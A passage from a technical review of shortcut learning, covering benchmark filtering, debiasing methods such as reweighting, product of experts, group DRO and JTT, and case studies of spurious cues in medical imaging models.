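Researchers can check for several of these problems before they publish a filtered benchmark. For example, they can repeatedly remove the same number of questions at random, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench. On the full MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by only 0.4 points. Many random subsets of 514 questions would reverse that order, so the reversal on B-Clean is weak evidence about the effect of removing text cues.

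A less sensitive rule would also reduce the influence of luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) drops a question only if several models' average score without the image is at least two thirds. If nine models guessed independently among four options, six or more would be right only about 1% of the time.

Experts should also relabel the surviving questions, ideally without seeing the official answers. This would show which official answers are wrong or disputed, and whether experts can answer the questions. Biologists scored only 50.3% on the full MicroVQA, with three minutes per question and many topics outside their specialism. A low model score on the 240 surviving questions is hard to interpret without a human score on the same questions.

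Finally, a model that took no part in the filtering should try the surviving questions with the key information withheld. If Ovcharov had tested the filtered law exam only on Haiku and the weaker models, it would have seemed free of shortcuts. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting a smaller benchmark. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a new test of visual perception, acknowledges that its final set of questions depends on the models used to screen it.

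## Can training make a model ignore a shortcut?

Debiasing can train a model to rely less on a shortcut, but only with information that the training items and their labels don't contain. Unlike filtering, it usually keeps the whole dataset and changes how much each item counts in training. Some methods need a description of the shortcut, and others need each item marked for whether the shortcut holds. The rest make an assumption about what shortcuts are like instead.

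### Reweighting

If researchers know the cue, they can first train a bias-only model, whose only input is the cue. For word overlap in natural language inference, for example, that input might be the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. The items this model labels correctly are the ones that can be solved from the cue alone.

The simplest method then reweights the training data. If the bias-only model assigns probability *b* to an item's correct label, the item gets a weight of 1 − *b* in the main model's training. An item whose label the cue predicts correctly (*b* = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.1, and an item for which the cue suggests the wrong label (*b* = 0.1) gets a weight of 0.9.

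Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, found a kind of cue for which reweighting barely helps. They added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that usually ruled out one of the three labels but gave no information about which of the other two was right. The bias-only model therefore gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every item, so almost all items got the same weight. On a test set with random tokens, ordinary training scored 68.1% and reweighting 70.4%. A model trained on data with random tokens scored 78.9%.

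### Product of experts

The other method that Clark and colleagues tested, the product of experts, reached 77.3% on the same test. It multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If the main model gives label *k* a probability of *p*ₖ and the bias-only model gives it *b*ₖ, the combined probability is

*p*ₖ*b*ₖ / Σ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the labels. The loss depends on the combined probability, but training adjusts only the main model. At test time the main model answers alone.

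Take a task with two labels and a main model that has learned nothing yet, so that it gives each label 0.5. Suppose the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9. The combined probability of the right label is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

With the usual loss, the error signal that drives learning is one minus this probability, so it is 0.1. Without the bias-only model, it would be 0.5.

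| Item | Bias-only model, right label | Combined | Error signal | Error signal in ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cue is wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each exception to the cue now counts nine times as much as an item that follows it. If the cue is right on 90 items out of 100, those 90 contribute a total of 9 (90 × 0.1), and the 10 exceptions also contribute 9 (10 × 0.9). These totals push the main model's weight on the cue in opposite directions, so they cancel at the first step. In ordinary training, the totals would be 45 and 5, and the model would start learning the cue immediately. Every item still pushes the model toward a perfectly reliable intended feature, but the total is 18 instead of 50, so the model learns that feature more slowly.

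He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed the same method independently and worked out its limits. If the bias-only model gives every label equal probability, training proceeds as usual. If it gives the right label a probability of 1, the error signal is zero and the main model learns nothing from the item. So when the cue is right on every item, the main model learns nothing. They showed this by putting the name of a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. When the name was the right label for 90% of the training items and random for the rest, ordinary models lost about 20 points on a test with random names, while the debiased ones lost at most about 5. When the name was right for every training item, both kinds of model did no better than chance.

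Multiplying the probabilities is strictly justified only if the cue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues broke this condition by adding a second token that marked the items where the first was unreliable. On those items, the main model learned to give the label indicated by the cue too little probability, 22.5% instead of the 33% that would be correct for a random token.

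To fix this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each item. But the main model can set this weight to zero and learn the cue itself, so they added a penalty that discourages it. On a version of VQA v2 whose common answers differ between training and test, accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the plain product of the two models' predictions, 48.7% with learned weights and 52.1% when the penalty was added. The last figure is too optimistic because they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, as they acknowledge.

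### Results on HANS

HANS, the test set on which word overlap misleads inference models, was an obvious target for these methods. Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI in each of the ways described above:

| Training | HANS | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned trust with penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

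The simple method worked best. It gained 7 points on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, and lost less than one point on the standard MNLI benchmark. However, guessing would score 50% on HANS, and scores varied a lot between runs.

He et al. reported larger changes when they looked only at the pairs where overlap misleads. They used F1, which is zero for a model that always predicts "entailment". Training with a bias-only model built on overlap and negation raised BERT's F1 from 7.8 to 70.9 on the lexical-overlap pairs, from 0.4 to 41.2 on the subsequence pairs and from 11.9 to 61.0 on the constituent pairs. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, while a weaker model's fell further, from 72.2% to 58.8%.

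One of their results is hard to reconcile with the explanation. BERT's F1 on the lexical-overlap pairs rose even higher, to 79.8, when the bias-only model received just the hypothesis. That model can't measure overlap without the premise, so at least some of the improvement must come from something other than cancelling the overlap cue. Perhaps giving less weight to easy items of any kind helps.

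Debiasing for HANS has not become much more effective since then. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a model on twelve families of rewritten sentences and raised its HANS score from 59.0% to 64.7%.

### Editing the training items

Counterfactual data consists of training items edited so that the cue changes but the label stays the same. It can be made by rewriting sentences or, for bird photographs, by using a program to paste each bird onto a random background. Unlike reweighting, this method works even if the cue always matches the label in the original data, because the edits create exceptions.

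Alavi did this with Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%. These edits were exact because Waterbirds images are composites, so a program can swap one layer. When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.0%. Across the datasets in that experiment, 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check actually changed the type of background.

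Editing mistakes can also do harm. In a variant of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue, Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and let some edits replace the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label. When 5% of the edits did this, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The wrong labels make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label than the watermark, so the model learns to use the watermark instead.

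### Group labels

Some datasets record the cue for every item, so researchers can divide the items into groups, such as waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, then minimises the highest average loss of any group, instead of the average loss over all items.

Suppose a cue predicts the correct label for 95% of items. A model that relies on the cue has a loss of 0.1 on those items and 2.0 on the exceptions, while a model that uses the intended feature has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is lower for the first model (0.195 versus 0.305). Group DRO instead minimizes the largest group loss, so it favors the second model (0.4 versus 2.0).

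*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how group DRO works in practice. The algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives each group a weight that grows when its loss is high. A large network can defeat this by memorising the few exceptions to the shortcut, because every group's loss is then close to zero and even the largest loss no longer reveals a problem. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights. It can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* items, for a chosen constant *C*. With *C* = 1, a group of 56 items gets an extra 0.13 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.02, which keeps training focused on the small group.

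Deep feature reweighting takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer of the network. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect both the bird and the background, and that the error comes from the last layer, which gives the background too much weight. Researchers fit a new last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

The assumption doesn't always hold. Alavi tested a related method, which retrains only the last layer, using edited images. On a network pretrained on ImageNet, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. On a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial cues in the pictures, it reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The second network had apparently never learned to detect the animals well enough for a new last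 layer to tell them apart.

Group labels also help little when a group is empty. In the cat and dog data, each of the four cues was right 95% of the time, so all four were wrong on about 6 images in a million, and the training set had only 8,000 images. On this data, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and last-layer retraining reached 43.6%.

### When nobody has labelled the cue

Just Train Twice, or JTT, guesses which items break the cue from the errors of an earlier model:

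1. Train a first model for a short time.
2. List the training items that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start, giving the listed items extra weight.

The first model's training must stop early, because a fully trained network may have memorised the exceptions and make no errors on them. JTT relies on the assumption that a briefly trained model has learned the shortcut and little else. Research on simplicity bias makes this plausible, but the first model's errors will also include blurred pictures and mislabelled examples, and JTT gives extra weight to those too.

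*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) applies the same idea to the product of experts. It replaces the bias-only model with a deliberately weak model trained on the complete items, so nobody has to describe the cue. Training then rewards the main model less for learning whatever the weak model can learn.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites, and doesn't require a description of the cue or group labels. It looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while the intended feature is right 75% of the time in both. A classifier that used the cue optimally would shift the log-odds of a label by 2.2 in the first environment and by 1.4 in the second. No single classifier can do both, so IRM rejects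 the cue. The best shift for the intended feature is 1.1 in both environments, so IRM keeps it, even though it is less accurate.

If the cue were right 90% of the time in both environments, it would also pass IRM's test. IRM can also fail with large networks. The usual version adds a penalty when a small change to the final classifier would reduce the loss in some environment. A network that has memorised all its training items has almost no loss left to reduce, so the penalty disappears whichever features the network uses. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons of robust training methods have often had mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes did as well as the best robust method.

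### Waterbirds and CelebA, then and now

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) collects the published worst-group accuracies for the three best-known methods, all from one earlier paper. The table lists them beside Alavi's 2026 results. Sagawa and colleagues reported the published figures for ordinary training when they introduced Waterbirds.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, published | Waterbirds, 2026 | CelebA, published | CelebA, 2026 |
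| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | none | 60.0% | 74.1% | 41.1% | 44.8% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9% | 92.2% | 88.3% | 89.9% |

The methods that use group labels directly held up well, but JTT did not. On CelebA, its gain over ordinary training shrank from 40 points to 5. Alavi used one optimiser for every method and always kept the model from the last round of training, rather than tuning JTT for each dataset, which may explain much of the difference. Alavi also proposes a competing method, but that doesn't obviously explain why JTT did so much worse than the other two.

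### Choosing the settings

JTT's dependence on tuning weakens its main attraction, which is that it needs no group labels for training. Someone has to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give the examples it gets wrong. The published results relied on group labels in the validation set, the held-out examples used to choose these settings.

According to *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024), several methods that train without group labels still need them to choose their settings. Choosing by average validation accuracy doesn't work, because the validation set normally contains the same cue as the training set. In one comparison on UrbanCars, where two cues correlate with the type of car, ordinary training reached 97.6% in-distribution accuracy and group DRO reached 91.6%. Choosing by that score would favor the ordinarily trained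 model, which relies on the cues. The paper proposes measuring how much worst-case performance a method loses when its settings are chosen without group labels, and calls this loss the Price of Unawareness.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) suggests a substitute for the missing labels. It deliberately trains a biased model, then groups the validation items by their true label and the biased model's answer, which gives four groups when there are two labels. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy across these groups, or the best accuracy on the worst group. This works to the extent that the biased model follows the cue, because otherwise the groups don't match the ones that matter.

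Even correct group labels don't help much if the groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on nine image datasets, most of them cut down to 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group in these reduced datasets had eight training images and two validation images. With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time has a one in four chance of a perfect score. Some methods did better with automatically generated group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable selection. On four of the nine datasets, they couldn't generate usable labels.

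Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy was 22% before any correction, 36% after last-layer retraining, 48% after group DRO and 63% after counterfactual knowledge distillation. The last method edits each image until the model's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

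The comparison gives an advantage to this method, which Bender helped to develop. The teacher is supposed to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a model trained on balanced data, and none of the other methods had such data. Last-layer retraining had to reuse the biased model's own training images, although its inventors recommend fresh ones, and in most of the datasets that left it with 32 images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made it less effective.

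### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but real images have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study the effect of two. Each image shows an urban or country car against a background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images.

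They measured how far accuracy fell below its in-distribution level when the background was wrong, when the object was wrong and when both were:

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, wrong background | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
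| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When both cues were labelled, group DRO reduced every drop but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 6 points. When only one cue was labelled, it reduced the model's reliance on that cue but increased its reliance on the other. Last-layer retraining had the same effects, but they were weaker.

JTT has no labels to identify which cue to suppress, so the cue it suppresses depends on how long the first model trains. After one pass through the data, the first model's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the first model after one pass, the drop for a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for a wrong object grew to 13.3. When it used the model after two passes, the background drop grew to 23.3 points and the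 object drop shrank to 5.3.

Alavi explains the effect by treating the features as votes. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5, and a picture has the right background but the wrong object. The total for the right label is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the model classifies the picture correctly. If training removes the background's vote, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model gets the picture wrong because the background shortcut no longer offsets the object shortcut.

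Removing the background's vote still helps in the worst case, when the background and object are both wrong, because it raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5. Removing the object's vote as well raises the total to 1. Alavi proves for a simple linear model that suppressing an additional cue can lower accuracy on particular groups but never on the worst group. Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this, since the drop in accuracy with both cues wrong shrank even when only one cue had labels. Results on a Waterbirds variant with watermarks also fit. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

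The same thing can happen with cues that nobody added deliberately. In ImageNet, many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to every test image, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer on images with altered textures so that the network would rely less on texture. After this retraining, adding the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 36 points, compared with 30 points after retraining on ordinary images.

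"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes training a separate last layer for each known cue and combining them. On UrbanCars, this method kept in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%, and accuracy dropped by only 5.9 points when both the background and the co-occurring object were misleading. But the method needs a list of the cues and a way to edit each one in the images.

### Vision-language models

Large models trained on images and text usually classify pictures without training on the benchmark, so there is no separate stage at which to debias them. Their robustness depends on their pretraining, and accuracy on ordinary tests predicts it poorly. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* studied 194 such models. Three with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The gap between the best and worst is larger than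 most of the gains from debiasing.

For models that answer questions about images, the most important shortcut may be to ignore the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that the training loss barely penalizes this shortcut when the answer is easy to predict from the question. Ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable loss by the amount of information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If there are two possible answers and the question already makes one of them 95% likely, even a perfectly clear image adds at most 0.29 bits.

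Ahmed and colleagues trained models on each question four times: with the right image, with a blank one, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and with an unrelated image. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline. They counted how often the models answered as though a blank or wrong image had been the right one. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, which they hadn't used in training, it fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy with the right image stayed within one point of the original.

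As a side effect, the models sometimes decline to answer when the image is valid. Four runs on the same model, differing only in random seed, did this on between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The result is also limited evidence that the models ignore the shortcut, because a model could learn to check that the picture matches the question and then answer from the question's wording as before. Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of the same kind as the right one, where a rough check of the subject isn't enough.

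*UNMASK* (2026) tested whether debiasing natural language inference models also helps them on other tasks. It trained BERT and RoBERTa on inference with several debiasing methods, then used them to classify sentiment and news topics without further training. Most of the methods lowered accuracy slightly. JTT raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 3 points on one task and 9 on the other. It raised BERT's by 2 points on one task but lowered it by 13 on the other, where results varied widely between runs.

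### The data doesn't say which feature is intended

Methods that claim to need no knowledge of the cue face a more basic objection. In the earlier example of star and moon images, shape and position both predict the label. A designer who wanted to sort the images by position would therefore have the same training set as one who wanted to sort them by shape. An algorithm that sees only the images and labels must produce the same model for both designers, so that model will be wrong for one of them.

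Exceptions to a cue don't always mean that the intended feature is more reliable. If 5% of waterbirds appear on land, the background is less reliable than the bird. But in Alavi's cats and dogs, an extreme case, ordinary training with the four cues available scored 99.2% in-distribution, while the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. A model that ignores the cues is therefore worse by the usual standard of machine learning, in-distribution performance.

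JTT and the weak-learner method avoid this problem by assuming that whatever a model learns first, or most easily, is the shortcut. When that assumption is wrong, they suppress part of the skill the model is meant to learn. He et al. saw this effect when their bias-only model used the words in both sentences but not their order. Words carry much of a sentence's meaning, so much of what this model learned was legitimate. Training against it lowered the SNLI accuracy of their simplest main model from 85.3% to 62.6%.

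Alavi's own method needs true labels to supply the missing information. It tries out many edits on the training images and flags those that change the model's output most. On the Waterbirds variant, it flagged changing the background, changing the watermark and replacing the bird with one of the other class. The model should be sensitive to the last of these. The method rejected that edit only because it then checked a sample of 50 edited images against their true labels and found that all 50 were now mislabelled. Without this check, it also trained the model to ignore the bird, and worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

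## How have shortcuts inflated the accuracy of medical imaging models?

In medical images, spurious features come from ordinary hospital work. Technicians place metal markers beside the patient, wards use different scanners, and tubes from treatment show up in the image. Any of these can correlate with a diagnosis.

Most studies of this problem report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Researchers usually compare a model's results on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data (internal testing) with its results on patients from other sites (external validation).

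### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They kept X-rays from an Indiana University network for external validation.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
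| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The model trained on both hospitals scored far higher than the models trained on one, but only when the test set mixed patients from both. Its AUC was 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital models.

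Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital strongly predicts the diagnosis. A rule that labels every Mount Sinai image "pneumonia" and every NIH image "no pneumonia" would be right for about 91% of the images with pneumonia and about 80% of those without it. The AUC of a yes/no rule is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test set by ranking patients by hospital alone.

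A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One trained for this purpose was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that marks the patient's left or right side was especially informative, but covering it would have done little to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

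To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they drew new datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
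| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance, which is good evidence for the hospital shortcut. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The lowest AUC, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730. In the first experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three models in Indiana. Pooling the hospitals made the internal score a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but it didn't clearly make the model worse.

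Using images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

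### COVID-19 cases and controls from different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. A model could get every label right by recognising the source, as in the fake-news corpus with no shared publishers. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, calls this "worst-case confounding".

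In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific papers, and the negatives came from the NIH. For a second, seemingly safer dataset, they took both classes from the Valencia region of Spain, although from different hospitals and periods.

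DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 in internal tests to 0.76 in external tests for one training set, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over it in the first case and 60% in the second. The AUC fell even when both classes came from one region.

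The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so differences in how the two datasets defined COVID-19 probably do not explain it. The original Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of the positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. Simpler networks had the same gap.

Attribution maps highlighted the left/right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features also mattered. This single pair of images shows that a marker can have a very large effect, but not how often it does.

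*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three other COVID-19 models on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and all had AUCs above 0.93. Their performance dropped steeply on outside data, and they could not separate realistic clinical classes on hospital data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that image sharpness and contrast help predict the label in COVIDx, but found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

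More carefully assembled data can produce lower but more stable scores. The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on internal data and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. At the chosen threshold, it missed about half of the COVID-19 cases. These results are probably a more realistic measure of how well a network can detect COVID-19 from an X-ray than an AUC of 0.99.

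### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. X-rays taken afterwards can still carry the label "pneumothorax", so a network can learn to predict the label by detecting the tube.

For Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the first clue came from reading through a network's errors on NIH X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. After labelling the drains in the test set, the researchers found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, while the overall figure was 0.87. (If all three had used the same negative images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, so the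 comparison sets must have differed somewhat.)

The overall score therefore mostly measures performance on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be life-threatening.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network relied on the tube, since lungs with a drain could also have had larger collapses that were easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence of the shortcut. Drains were not equally common in men and women, and a pneumothorax model's performance differed significantly by sex. When the researchers balanced the test data by drain, the difference was no longer significant. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of this difference.

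External validation may not reveal this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects drains could score well at a new site and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who don't yet have drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned about this.

### Ink and colour charts in skin images

Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink before removing it. In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma classifier on the same 130 lesions with and without surgical ink. Without ink, it correctly identified 84% of the harmless moles as harmless. With ink, that figure fell to 46%, and it rose to 97% after the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures. The likely cause is that ink appeared more often with melanomas than with harmless moles in the training images.

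Ink caused false alarms, but a cue that appears with harmless lesions could make a model miss a cancer. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the ISIC skin collection, in which colour calibration charts appear only beside benign lesions. Earlier researchers had added the charts to pictures of malignant lesions and erased them from benign ones, and confirmed that classifiers used the charts.

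### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts by changing which patients were in the test set. Their model detected fractures on Mount Sinai hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then paired each fracture with an X-ray of an unbroken hip from a patient who was similar in more and more respects:

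| Matched on | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Patient variables and hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

Once patients with and without fractures were similar in all these respects, the model did about as well as guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any X-ray, and adding the X-ray didn't help.

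The study's design made a shortcut likely, though. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the output in ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so they may have retained little information about the bone. The researchers chose this simple method because they needed to train many models quickly.

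They also tested another group's hip-fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. It had trained on twice as many X-rays, with a higher share of fractures. Fewer variables were available for matching, so the test was less strict, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect fractures if the images show them clearly enough.

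### Predicting beer drinking from a knee

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by training a network to predict something the image shouldn't reveal. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

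An AUC of 0.73 for predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays is easy to recognize as the result of shortcuts, because nobody expects beer to leave a mark on the knee. The same AUC could have passed for a discovery if the label had been an early sign of a disease. The networks could have used traces of the clinic or the X-ray machine, since diets differ between regions, or the patient's sex, since men and women differ both in their knees and in how much beer they drink. The experiment shows how much accuracy such shortcuts can provide, but the AUC alone doesn't identify which ones the networks used.

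### Sex, age and race

Demographic shortcuts are a particular problem because they can work at many hospitals. Suppose 10% of men and 5% of women have a disease, and equal numbers of each are tested. A network that based its predictions only on the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.59 at every hospital with those rates. Its AUC would be 0.5 among men alone or women alone.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise sex from chest X-rays still performed well on images from other hospitals. They warn that a COVID-19 model could therefore get part of its external score from recognising sex. They make the same argument about the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks also recognised well on new data. In their own datasets, however, that cue would have misled a model trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Front-to-back views made up 58% of COVID-19 images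 and 5% of negatives in the Spanish dataset, but 26% of COVID-19 images and 40% of negatives in the other.

A demographic shortcut can also make a model less accurate for some groups than for others. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models that encoded more demographic information in their internal representations tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Correcting the models reduced these gaps on data from the site where they were trained, with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other sites. The models that were fairest at new sites were often those that encoded the least demographic information, rather than those with the smallest gap at the original site.

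This is likely because the link between a patient group and a disease varies with who goes to each hospital and why. A correction tuned to one hospital's patients can be wrong for another's. Hospitals therefore need to check error rates for each group among their own patients, even if the developer has corrected the model.

### Equipment as a cue in newer kinds of imaging

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue produces as it absorbs the light. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that four devices of the same commercial model each left their own pattern of noise. They used images of 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries and 142 healthy volunteers, taken with two of the devices, to see whether a network could exploit these patterns.

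Even after extensive correction of the images, a network could identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. It still reached 0.74 when given a 3 by 3 millimetre patch at one wavelength. The device was an easier feature to learn than the disease, for which the AUC was about 0.77.

The researchers then varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data. With equal group sizes, a correlation of 0.5 means that one device scanned 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people. At that level, the network did well only if the test data had a similar imbalance. It tended to call people ill if they were scanned on one device and healthy if they were scanned on the other. The bias was noticeable even at a correlation of 0.25. When the devices were balanced in the training data, performance was stable on all the test sets.

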